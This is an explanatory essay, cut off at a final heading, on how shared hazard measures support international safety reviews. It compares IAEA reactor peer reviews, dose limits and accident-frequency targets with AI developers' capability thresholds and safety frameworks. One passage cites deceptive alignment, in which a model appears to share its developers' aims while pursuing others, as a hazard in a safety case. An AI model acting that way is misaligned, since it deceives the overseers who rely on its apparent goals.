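# Shared Hazard Measures and the International Safety Review of AI

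## What a shared yardstick does in a safety review

In an international safety review, experts from several countries visit a plant, company or government regulator, examine how it controls the dangers of its work, and report what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run such reviews of nuclear power plants since 1982 through its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme. According to the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines*, the teams compare each plant's actual practices with the agency's written safety standards. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) each publish their own account of the dangers they watch for, and these accounts differ. Can experts from several countries judge an AI developer's safety if they do not agree on what counts as dangerous?

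A hazard yardstick is an agreed way to say how dangerous something is. What it does in a safety review depends on which kind of agreement is missing. The yardstick has several parts, and some matter more to a reviewer than others.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a potential for harm. A can of petrol in a garage is a hazard even if nobody ever strikes a match near it, and so is the used fuel in a reactor's storage pool. Risk adds how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The IAEA, in its safety glossary, gives one common formula for it:

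R = Σ pᵢCᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and Cᵢ is a measure of its consequence. Suppose a warehouse has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a leak that would cost $10,000, and a 1 in a million chance of a fire that would cost $100 million. Each adds $100 a year to the sum, though few owners would treat the two alike. The IAEA calls it controversial to add up scenarios whose consequences differ this widely. Putting a fraud and an epidemic on one scale raises the same difficulty.

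A limit is a value that nobody may exceed, such as a motorway speed limit. A dose limit is the highest radiation dose that a worker or member of the public may receive from regulated activities in a set period. The IAEA reserves "limit" for strict criteria of this kind, where a breach might bring a legal sanction, and suggests "reference level" for a value that only prompts a closer look.

Targets are softer. A hospital that aims to see emergency patients within four hours may owe an explanation, rather than a fine, when it fails. Nuclear regulators use targets for the frequency of reactor accidents, among other things. *Position Paper on Safety Goals* (2011) comes from MDEP, a programme in which national regulators compare their evaluations of new reactor designs. Under the paper's scheme, a missed target needs a justification and may lead to enforcement, and even a design that only just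 meets the target needs an explanation of why it does no better.

Rules also differ in what they require. An outcome standard sets a required result, such as a limit on the bacteria in a food sample or on the dose a worker may receive. A process standard covers how an organisation manages safety but does not set a level of risk. For example, it may require a kitchen to log its fridge temperatures or a plant to train its operators.

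Peer review is an examination by outside experts, who report findings but cannot compel changes. *Peer Review*, a study of practice at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes it as states assessing another state's performance to help it improve. The OSART teams do something similar for power plants. The IAEA says their visits are neither regulatory inspections nor audits against national rules.

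### Four things to agree on

A yardstick combines a quantity, a method of measuring it, a threshold, and a response when someone crosses it. People can agree on one of these and disagree on the rest. For example, two neighbouring countries may both limit the alcohol in a driver's blood but measure it differently, one with a roadside breath test and the other with a blood sample. They may also set different limits, such as 0.5 and 0.8 grams per litre, and different penalties, such as a fine and the loss of a licence.

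Some of these gaps matter more than others. If both countries use the same test, a reading of 0.6 means the same thing in both, and an outside expert can compare their drivers even though the law treats them differently. A common limit of 0.5 helps much less if the two tests give different readings for the same person, who may then pass in one country and fail in the other. So for anyone whose job is to compare, a shared quantity and a shared method matter more than a shared value.

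Agreement on a value also does not require settled science. International radiation standards assume that the risk of effects such as cancer rises in direct proportion to dose, even at the smallest doses. The IAEA describes this hypothesis as unproven, and probably unprovable, at low doses, but uses it as the most defensible basis for standards.

### Capability thresholds and the people who might check them

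In AI, the nearest thing to a yardstick is the capability threshold, a level of ability (in cyberattack, for instance) at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, policies that state the severe risks the company tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the companies building the most capable models have accepted the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for such thresholds, and that new laws increasingly also require safety frameworks.

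Requiring a threshold settles very little about how to measure it. Many frameworks ask about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with a stated baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that many frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI. Each new model may then look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger keeps growing. The paper also finds that frameworks often don't specify whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert. Two developers could therefore both test carefully for uplift and still measure different things.

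Government institutes are obvious candidates to carry out reviews. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, took up safety cases as a research topic in 2024 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Independent evaluators could also do the work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has already compared twelve published safety policies. Some proposals would split the work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a survey of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, describes a scheme in which private auditors check governance and security under public oversight, while public bodies take part directly in the model evaluations most critical to safety.

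### What reviewers do with a yardstick

Any of these reviewers would have to decide where to look. OSART teams start with a list of review areas, from leadership and training to chemistry and accident management, with references to the relevant standards for each. But the IAEA tells its experts that the guidelines are not exhaustive and expects them to judge which topics deserve more depth.

A shared yardstick also helps show how serious a finding is. A cracked stair and a disabled alarm are both defects, and a plant manager needs to know which to fix first. The IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* describes three possible results of comparing a plant with the agency's standards. A recommendation means operational safety should improve, a suggestion identifies an opportunity to improve it further, and a good practice is something outstanding that others could copy.

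Reviewers can also return to check for change, usually about 18 months after the main mission. World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports that the IAEA found plants had by then resolved, or made satisfactory progress on, more than 95% of the issues. The figure is the IAEA's assessment of its own programme and measures whether operators acted on the findings, not whether accidents became less likely.

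Comparing two organisations is the hardest of these tasks, even in nuclear safety. MDEP found that regulators often ended up comparing detailed requirements, such as temperature limits inside the reactor core. They had trouble resolving the differences because each regulator had based its goals on its own principles and assumptions, usually for one specific technology.

Without a shared yardstick, comparison is probably the first part of a safety review to fail. If one AI developer tests its models with novices and another tests with experts, reviewers cannot say which developer is safer, even after thorough visits to both. Grading the defects fails soon afterwards, because reviewers may all accept that a missing test is a defect and still disagree about whether it is serious enough for the developer to hold back a model.

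Tracking change depends less on a shared yardstick, since a team can compare a developer's results with its earlier ones as long as the developer keeps the same measure. Developers don't always do so. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, for example, left its cyber threshold undecided in one version of its policy and dropped the category from a 2026 version. Choosing where to look should depend least on a shared yardstick, because an experienced engineer can spot an ignored alarm or an unread incident log without a numerical measure.

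### Whether the yardstick must come first

The case for agreeing on yardsticks before reviews begin rests on incentives. Anterola and colleagues argue that if outsiders cannot check a company's thresholds or compare them with those of other companies, the company can release a model quickly while claiming much the same safety commitments as its competitors. Stricter competitors then come under pressure to loosen their own triggers. Peer review could make this worse, because a team that holds each developer only to that developer's own framework will tend to give the cleanest report to the one with the laxest thresholds.

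Their remedy is a common minimum threshold that every developer must treat as a trigger, though each may set a stricter one, and a shared procedure for measuring it. Outsiders could use these to compare and audit companies straight away, but enforcement would have to wait for a body with the power to impose consequences. Nuclear practice lends this view some support. An earlier edition of the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* describes the nuclear standards behind the agency's reviews as the consensus of its member states.

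Anterola and colleagues could not derive a defensible floor for biological risk because the evidence is too thin, and they present the parameter values in their cyber model as illustrations. A strict rule that review must wait for a shared yardstick would therefore leave biological misuse unreviewed for as long as the evidence stayed thin, and thin evidence is a poor reason not to review it.

*Peer reviews* (Conzelmann, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which OECD reviews bring national policies closer to international standards. Governments may learn from one another through benchmarking, or peers and the public may press a government to comply. Those who would start reviews without a yardstick can point to the learning, which can begin with much less than the standard that pressure to comply requires.

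The OECD's reviews of foreign aid show this in practice. In Devpolicy Blog's interview *The judgement of their peers* (2012), the OECD's Karen Jorgensen described progress towards common reference points for reviews that were already running, and said these reference points were "not yet standards, strictly speaking". The committee behind the reviews is also a forum where donor countries set standards, according to the OECD's *DAC Peer Review Methodology, Updated 2023* (2023), so what reviewers learn on a visit can easily reach the people who set them.

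Safety engineering offers a different argument for starting early. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence. Outsiders can examine similar decisions at an AI company before anyone has agreed on a capability threshold. They can ask who had the authority to stop a training run and what evidence that person received.

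Nuclear regulators have also had unresolved disagreements. In 2011, 29 years after the OSART programme began, MDEP reported that regulators still expressed their safety goals in many different ways.

These precedents have limits. Nobody uses an aid review to decide whether a product may go on sale. The nuclear teams worked from common written standards, even though numerical goals varied between countries. Feakins and colleagues themselves count setting an acceptable level of risk among the usual steps of risk management, so reviewers who have evidence about process must still decide how much risk is acceptable.

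What a review needs in advance therefore depends on its purpose. A team that comes to share experience can start with good practice and its own judgement. If the team's report is to decide whether a company may release a model, somebody has to settle beforehand which measured value calls for action and what that action is. Otherwise, whoever reads the report will in effect make the decision.

### Whether nuclear safety is the right comparison

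Some critics think nuclear institutions are the wrong model for governing AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear weapons posed a known, quantifiable danger from early in their development, and that making them requires special materials that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is general-purpose software and much harder to contain, and as of June 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence that it posed a catastrophic risk. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) adds a political difference: countries could create the IAEA because they agreed on what the global danger was, whereas AI experts still debate whether, when and how the gravest threats would unfold. Hatz finds that this lack of consensus is a common objection in the literature.

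Much of this criticism applies to work other than safety review. The IAEA's safeguards inspections, which check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, depend on measurable traces. Its safety reviewers mostly watch people at work, interview them and read records, which they could also do at a software company. The horror of Hiroshima created a consensus about the bomb, but regulators had to work out separately how rare a reactor accident ought to be and, as MDEP shows, they did not all do so in the same way. Hatz defends the comparison more broadly, arguing that it can be useful precisely where the two fields differ, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

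The complaint that AI hazards are poorly defined is harder to answer. Feakins and colleagues base their example safety case on two "hazardous events". One is a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A burst pipe in a reactor is an event in the ordinary sense, because it happens at a particular moment and engineers can estimate how often. A capability is more like a can of petrol, because its consequences depend on who gets hold of the model and what they want. A reviewer inside the company may have no way to observe either.

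Afina and Lewis would rather borrow staged releases, audits and risk assessments from medicines regulation. But a medicines regulator also has to decide which side effects are tolerable and how to count them, so reviewers who followed its example would still have to agree on the same four things.

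## Radiation dose limits and reactor accident frequency targets

Nuclear safety uses two different kinds of number. A radiation dose is a physical quantity that specialists can estimate from an instrument reading, while an accident frequency is calculated with a model, because most of the accidents it covers have never happened. Governments agree closely on dose limits but much less closely on accident frequency targets, so anyone who cites nuclear safety as an example for AI needs to say which of the two they mean.

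### What a dose measures

Specialists calculate a radiation dose from the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. They adjust this figure for the type of radiation, because some types do more damage than others, and for the sensitivity of the exposed organs. The result is in sieverts (Sv) or, since a sievert is a very large dose, millisieverts (mSv). The average person receives between 2 and 3 mSv a year from rocks, cosmic rays and other natural sources.

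Nuclear workers wear dosimeters, small devices that record their radiation exposure. People living near the plant don't, so operators measure what the plant releases into air and water and calculate how much of it people might breathe in, eat or drink. That calculation relies on assumptions about things such as diets and winds. But two competent laboratories reading the same worker's dosimeter should get nearly the same answer, and if they don't, they can test their equipment against a source of known strength.

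*Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995), by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, distinguishes two kinds of harm. Severe tissue damage is certain above some high dose and never occurs below it, while the chance of cancer rises with the dose. At the doses that plants normally produce, cancer is the main concern. The group estimates that a dose of 100 mSv has about a 1 in 200 chance of eventually causing death.

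### From a scientific commission to national law

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommends that a worker receive no more than 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year. For a member of the public, it recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year, not counting natural radiation or the person's own medical treatment. The IAEA has adopted these values in its safety standards, and most governments have written similar ones into law. In 2011 MDEP reported that every country it considered had limits for workers and for the public, and that these generally conformed to the IAEA standard.

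The US dose limit for the public matches the international one, but the United States has no five-year average limit for workers. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) gives the annual US limits as 5 rem for a worker and 0.1 rem for the public. The rem is an older unit, and these figures equal 50 mSv and 1 mSv. An American worker who received 40 mSv every year would stay within US law but would exceed the international five-year total of 100 mSv during the third year.

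The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group describes the public dose limit as the ICRP's judgement of where unacceptable risk begins. A limit does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones. If risk rises linearly with dose, 1 mSv carries roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fatal cancer.

Besides setting dose limits, the ICRP asks that any activity that exposes people to radiation do more good than harm, and that doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), after allowing for economic and social factors. Suppose a repair job would give a welder 8 mSv, well under the limit. If the plant can halve that dose by moving a portable shield, ALARA requires it to do so, but the plant would not have to spend ten million dollars to avoid one more millisievert.

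### The dispute over low doses

The straight-line assumption is hard to test at low doses because cancer is so common. About 40% of Americans develop it during their lives, and David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, told Texas Public Radio that researchers have to look for a very small increase on top of that very large background. The assumption predicts about five extra deaths among 10,000 people who each receive 10 mSv, about 4,000 of whom would develop cancer anyway.

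The dose limits have remained in place despite this uncertainty and, in the United States, a recent political challenge. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the straight-line model behind it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would drop ALARA but keep the straight-line model. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the commission considered naming a dose below which radiation would count as safe, but rejected the idea because the scientific evidence did not support it. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) explains that the rule would leave the basic limits unchanged but add a process for planned work that takes a worker over the usual limit.

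Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compared ALARA to a road sign that sets a speed limit of 55 and then tells drivers to go as slowly as is reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, similarly complained to Texas Public Radio that people differ on what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to maintain protective practices. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The rule could take effect early in 2027.

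Both sides have a point. "Reasonable" has no unit, so an inspector and an operator can read the same badge and disagree about whether the plant has done enough. But a limit alone gives an operator no reason to spend money on cutting a dose from 40 mSv to 10 mSv. Both sides accept the sievert as the unit of dose and agree on how to read a badge, although they disagree about what operators must do below the limit.

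### How a model produces an accident frequency

Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that would seriously damage the fuel. Regulators can't check the estimate by watching a single reactor, because one with a true frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year will most likely run for its whole life without such an accident, and so will one with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. Even a fleet of 400 reactors at 1 in 10,000 would have one core damage accident every 25 years on average, so it would take decades to correct the estimate from experience.

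Analysts therefore build a probabilistic safety assessment, a model that combines the frequencies of initiating events with the failure probabilities of safety systems. The following example uses hypothetical numbers for a single accident sequence.

Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling pumps, and each fails 1 time in 50. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to restore power some other way before the fuel overheats, and they fail 1 time in 10. The frequency of core damage by this route is:

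1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500,000 per year

That is 2 accidents per million reactor-years. Other events can also damage the core, and the analyst works out each sequence in the same way and adds up the results. A very small model might look like this:

| What starts the accident | How often | Chance that the defences then fail | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | Once in 20 years | 1 in 25,000 | 2 |
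| Loss of the normal cooling water supply | Once in 5 years | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |
| Small pipe break | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Fire in a cable room | Once in 1,000 years | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| Total | | | 7 |

A common target for new reactors is 1 in 100,000 per year, or 10 per million reactor-years, so this plant passes comfortably.

But the calculation multiplied 1 in 50 by 1 in 50, which is correct only if the generators fail independently of each other. They may share a maintenance crew, a batch of bad fuel or a basement that floods. Suppose 1 in every 20 generator failures has a cause that disables the other generator as well. The chance of losing both is then:

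(0.02 × 0.05) + (0.02 × 0.95)² ≈ 0.00136

The earlier figure was 0.0004. The accident frequency from the grid sequence rises from 2 to 6.8 per million reactor-years, which raises the total from 7 to 11.8, so the plant no longer meets the target. If 1 failure in 10 has a shared cause, the total is 16.6. The plant and the reliability of each generator have not changed.

A shared cause can disable several backups at once, as in 2011, when one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi. Computerised assessments often produce very low probabilities by combining moderate failure rates as if they were independent. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group warned in 1995 that only a critical study of the system can justify this. It advised against claiming a total accident frequency much below 1 in a million per year, because analysts can hardly be sure they have not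 missed an accident sequence that is about as rare. It added that claims below 1 in 10 million are usually very difficult to demonstrate.

British practice guards against this kind of optimism. According to an annex to the IAEA's *Hierarchical Structure of Safety Goals for Nuclear Installations*, designers generally can't claim that duplicated equipment fails less often than a set limit, somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 demands. For faults more likely than 1 in 1,000 a year, they need a second form of protection that works differently, because a single flood can disable every copy of the same generator.

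### Why totals differ between models

Two teams may also disagree about what counts as core damage before they calculate anything. Holmberg and Knochenhauer (2009), in *Challenges in the Application of Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants*, found that some organisations define it precisely, for instance as fuel hotter than 1,204°C at any point, while others refer more loosely to a core that stays uncovered for a long time. The temperature limit applies to fuel with zirconium alloy cladding. According to the IAEA, the metal starts to oxidise very rapidly at this temperature, before the fuel melts, and engineers would not expect the same figure for stainless steel.

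Risk estimates also depend on what the model covers. A complete model includes periods of low power and shutdown, along with fires, floods and earthquakes, but many models have left some of these out. Holmberg and Knochenhauer report that estimates can change a lot over time as analysts widen the scope, revise the data or add detail, and that the calculated risk mostly goes up. A plant can therefore appear to become more dangerous because its owners have studied it better, and a regulator who penalized them for the increase would discourage such study.

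The people who do the modelling may also want a particular answer. Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, write that Japanese utilities report core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year. A target of 1 in 10,000 would give these utilities no reason to improve. A strict target of 1 in a million might be worse, they argue, because utilities could adjust their models, consciously or not, until the plant passed. They add that Japan's regulator mostly comments on the utilities' assessments in general terms and doesn't verify them independently. The paper gives no example of a utility that adjusted its model, but the example of the generators shows that a small adjustment would be enough.

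The models can still be useful. An assessment can show that a plant depends heavily on one pump, or that fires in a certain room matter more than pipe breaks, even if its estimate of the total accident frequency is wrong by a factor of three. Holmberg and Knochenhauer found that numerical goals tend to make assessments more realistic, since an analyst who combines pessimistic assumptions may conclude that a good plant misses the goal.

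### How fatality goals became reactor targets

The frequency of core damage doesn't directly measure harm to people, so regulators need a way to connect the two. The best-known link comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decided that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of death that people already face. It applied this to early deaths from reactor accidents, for people within about a mile of the plant, and to cancer deaths from the plant's operation, for people within about 10 miles.

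The IAEA puts Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident, such as a car crash, at about 5 in 10,000, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million. It puts their yearly risk of dying from cancer at about 2 in 1,000, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million.

These goals proved hard to apply, because estimating deaths adds large uncertainties to those already in the reactor model. It requires modelling how radioactive material leaves the plant, how the weather spreads it, how people evacuate, and how much reaches their bodies. NRC staff therefore settled on two measures closer to the plant itself, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. A large early release is one that escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The tenfold difference comes from an assumption that the containment building, which surrounds the reactor, fails in at most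 one core damage accident in ten.

To show that the working targets satisfy the original goals, the calculation uses results from a study of a single plant, Surry in Virginia. In the worst scenario considered, a large early release gives a person within a mile a 3 in 100 chance of early death. With a core damage accident and an open containment, a person within 10 miles has a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. So:

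- Early death: 1/100,000 × 3/100 = 3 in 10 million a year, against a goal of 5 in 10 million.
- Cancer death: 1/10,000 × 4/1,000 = 4 in 10 million a year, against a goal of 20 in 10 million.

Both targets meet the public health goals, but other values would too. The cancer goal alone would allow a core damage frequency of 5 in 10,000, five times the target. The consequence figures also cover only accidents that start inside the plant, which leaves out those caused by earthquakes. Holmberg and Knochenhauer say the frequencies used in many countries are based on what assessments of real plants had shown to be achievable. The targets seem to be convenient round numbers that were checked against the public health goals rather than derived from them.

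Britain reached similar figures by a different method. Its operators aimed to keep the most exposed person's annual risk of death below 1 in a million. If every core damage accident killed that person, the core damage frequency would also have to stay below 1 in a million a year. The IAEA explains that much higher frequencies met the aim in practice, and the operators used 1 in 100,000 a year for new plants and 1 in 10,000 for older ones.

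Goals based on individual deaths can also permit accidents that a society would not accept. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group gives the example of a goal that nobody's risk of death from a plant should exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. If a dose of 100 mSv kills 1 person in 200, an accident that gives someone this dose could happen once every 500 years, or with a chance of nearly 1 in 10 over a plant's 40-year life. The group thought this would probably be intolerable, given the emergency measures that would follow, and suggested a frequency of about 1 in 10,000 a year. Fukushima supports its caution. Zheng and colleagues point out that radiation from the accident did limited direct harm to health, but the accident contaminated a large area and drove residents from their homes for years, and a count of deaths leaves out nearly all of that.

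### What regulators ask for

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey by the Nuclear Energy Agency, the OECD's nuclear body. More than twenty national organisations contributed to the survey. The table gives some of the core damage criteria it collected.

| Country | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
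| Japan, United States | 1 in 10,000 | Objective |
| China, Romania, Slovenia, South Korea | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Objective |
| Hungary | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants, 1 in 100,000 for new ones | Limit |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | Objective for existing plants, limit for new ones |
| India, Netherlands | 1 in 1,000,000 | Limit |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden | None set by the regulator | |

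Gordon and colleagues see strong convergence among the targets, typically around 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for large releases. That fairly describes the middle of the range, but the highest and lowest targets differ by a factor of 100, and four regulators set no such target. In Sweden, the companies must choose and defend their own criteria, which vary between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The British regulator sets targets for doses and deaths instead of core damage, and leaves the operator to work out what they require of a reactor.

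A country with a stricter target doesn't necessarily have safer plants, because the targets cover different things. France, for instance, has a limit of 1 in 100,000 for new plants that includes fires, earthquakes and other hazards, and an objective of 1 in a million that excludes them. A plant could meet both, but a reader who saw only the smaller figure might think France's limit was ten times stricter than it is.

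Most of these criteria apply to one reactor at a time, which can understate the risk to people who live near several. A site with six reactors, each at 1 in 100,000, has a combined frequency of about 6 in 100,000 if the accidents are independent. The Fukushima accident, in which several reactors failed together, led regulators to take more interest in the risk from a whole site. Britain already calculates the risk of death for the whole site, while South Korea calculates it for each reactor separately.

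### What counts as a large release

Regulators don't even share a definition of a large release. Finland and Japan set the threshold at 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance that can make land uninhabitable. (One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) Canada uses the same threshold but also counts any release that forces long-term relocation. Czech operators count a release of more than 1% of the caesium within 10 hours of the fuel damage, and Swedish operators use 0.1% of the core's contents. Hungary describes a large release in words, and France refers to "unacceptable consequences" without defining them.

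Suppose a reactor core holds 200,000 terabecquerels of caesium-137, and an accident releases 500 of them in the first few hours. That is five times the Finnish threshold for a large release, but below the Czech one, which would be 2,000 terabecquerels. A Finnish and a Czech analyst could agree on every detail of the plant and run the same model, yet report different frequencies for large releases.

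Countries also define "early" differently. In Finland it means within about four or five hours of the start of the accident, whereas the Czech Republic counts from when the fuel is damaged. Holmberg and Knochenhauer found much more variation in release criteria than in core damage criteria. They suggest this is because regulators use the size and timing of a release to judge health effects indirectly, and no single measure of a release is a good guide to those effects. For example, a criterion that covers only early releases ignores later ones that might still contaminate a region.

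Some of the values are also very ambitious. India's limit for large early releases is 1 in 10 million per year, and Swedish operators have set the same figure as an objective. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group thought claims became very difficult to demonstrate at about this level. Other regulators avoid a figure. The Netherlands requires designers of new plants to have "practically eliminated" large early releases, which leaves room for argument about what "practically" means.

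### The same figure with different consequences

Hungary and South Korea both set a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants, Hungary as a limit and South Korea as an objective. Finland uses 1 in 100,000 as an objective for old plants and a limit for new ones, which is sensible because changing a design costs less than modifying a built plant. It sometimes seems unclear which term applies. Gordon and colleagues, for example, list India's criteria as limits in their table but describe them in the text as indicative.

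The difference shows when an operator wants to modify a plant. Suppose the change would raise the estimated frequency of core damage by 2 accidents per million reactor-years. Under the criteria in the survey, the Czech Republic could allow it if the effect on early releases was small and the plant's total frequencies stayed within limits. South Korea would require a detailed assessment. Switzerland allows only a twentieth of that increase, and Hungary allows none.

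Each British target has an upper level that new plants should meet and a much lower one below which the regulator generally stops pressing for further improvements. Zheng and colleagues write that a plant above the upper level must stop operating, or can't get a licence, whatever the cost of fixing it. But the British annex published by the IAEA states that the targets are not mandatory and that inspectors may allow higher risks in specific situations. The law does require operators to reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, even at a plant that has met every target.

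In the United States, accident frequencies help the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide which new requirements are worth imposing. If a measure is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the NRC must require it regardless of cost. For other measures, the NRC first checks whether they would reduce risk enough to justify a full cost-benefit analysis. The commission said from the start that its safety goals would not be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

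Holmberg and Knochenhauer found that most countries treated their criteria as targets or indicators, and that regulators usually avoided strict enforcement. Strict limits are easier to explain to the public, but uncertainty in the models makes it hard to show that a plant complies, and people may stop looking for weaknesses once they meet a limit. The regulators' caution seems right, given how much one assumption about two generators can change a total.

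### How much is agreed

Countries agree on the quantity used for radiation dose and, at least for workers, on a method of measuring it that laboratories can check against a physical standard. Most countries set the same limit for the public, and their limits for workers are similar. They also respond to doses above the limit in fairly uniform ways, because the limit is law. Below the limit, an operator's duties depend on a judgement about what is reasonable, and the United States may soon stop requiring that judgement.

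For core damage, countries largely agree on the quantity to measure and the general method, but they agree less on the rest. Analysts everywhere do the same arithmetic but choose different boundaries, data and assumptions about shared failures. Most of the values lie within a factor of ten of each other, which may be less than the uncertainty in a single estimate. The responses range from a legal prohibition to a request for an explanation. For large releases, countries also differ on the quantity to measure, so the similarity between their frequencies is partly a coincidence of round numbers.

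In 2009 Holmberg and Knochenhauer saw no strong momentum towards harmonising the criteria, because that would mean harmonising the regulatory systems around them. Regulators can accept the differences because they don't base their decisions on the total accident frequencies. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group advised them to judge a plant mainly by the quality of its successive layers of protection, with probabilities as a supplement. Engineers can inspect those layers, such as a flood door or a second cooling system, without knowing whether the plant's core damage frequency is 7 or 12 in a million.

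## What nuclear peer reviewers compare a plant or country against

Nuclear regulators treat total accident frequencies with caution, and visiting experts hardly use them. An IAEA team compares a plant with written standards on how to run it, most of which set no level of risk. Governments that review one another under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the subject, work from even more general language. Nuclear peer review therefore mostly doesn't rest on agreed risk numbers, although numbers do matter for radiation doses and for routine events such as unplanned shutdowns.

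### Preparing for a mission

An operator requests an OSART mission through its national regulator or another government body, 18 to 24 months in advance. About a year before the visit, the two IAEA staff members who will lead the team go to the plant to agree on the scope. The standard scope covers ten areas: leadership, training, operations, maintenance, technical support, learning from past events, radiation protection, chemistry, emergency preparedness and accident management.

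The IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes probabilistic safety assessment as an optional review area, which plants can add if they want a closer look at how they use their accident models. The key requirements that the IAEA lists for this area cover matters such as whether the plant documents its assessment and keeps it up to date, but none specifies an acceptable core damage frequency.

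The plant then assesses itself against the same standards that the team will use. It can declare any gap it finds, along with an analysis of the causes and a plan to fix it. If the team agrees that the problem is real and the plan is reasonable, it records a "self-identified issue" and gives the plant credit for the work. This gives managers a reason to disclose problems before the team finds them.

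Up to 16 outside reviewers join the two leaders. Each reviewer needs at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field and at least five years in charge of the kind of work they will review. None may come from the host country.

### Watching people work

The visit lasts about two and a half weeks. After a tour of the plant, each reviewer works on one area with a counterpart from the plant's staff. Reviewers read procedures and records, interview people and watch them work. They generally spend more than half their time in the field. The IAEA wants the interviews to be a "give and take" between colleagues.

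Direct observation matters because a plant can have an excellent procedure that nobody follows. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2024) describes an example from the team's 2023 visit to Tihange 3, a Belgian reactor. Maintenance workers were about to replace a pressure sensor on an emergency diesel generator. Their briefing did not cover ordinary workplace hazards, although the plant required this and operations staff had covered them in their own briefing for the same job.

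Every afternoon the reviewers go over the day's facts with their counterparts, and then the whole team meets to compare findings. A plant representative attends this meeting and can correct misunderstandings. The host can also comment on the draft report. The IAEA releases the final version after 90 days, unless the host country asks to keep it confidential.

### From facts to findings

To write a finding, reviewers group similar facts, state the underlying problem in one sentence, and add its possible effect on safety. They then write the advice by restating the problem as a goal for the plant, without specifying how to reach it. At least one of the facts should concern what people do, because a gap in the paperwork alone is weak evidence.

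A finding must also cite the relevant paragraph of a safety standard. The IAEA does not accept its other technical publications, including the reports of the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, as grounds for a finding. So a reviewer who thinks a plant's estimated accident frequency is too high can't base a finding on the group's advice about such frequencies.

Reviewers make a recommendation, worded with "should", when the plant does not adequately meet a standard. Otherwise they can only make a suggestion, worded with "should consider". A good practice must have a proven benefit and be markedly better than what reviewers have seen elsewhere.

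Choosing between a recommendation and a suggestion takes judgement. At Tihange 3, about half of the caged ladders in the turbine hall had no chain or gate at the top to stop a fall, and several people lacked the required protective equipment. The plant's own observers found that 83% of the most dangerous behaviour they recorded in 2022 broke its life-saving rules. The review team cited a standard that requires everyone on site to comply with safety rules, but made only a suggestion. Under the IAEA's guidelines, reviewers also consider how much a problem matters to operational safety, and experienced people can disagree about that.

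### Sixty-eight temporary modifications

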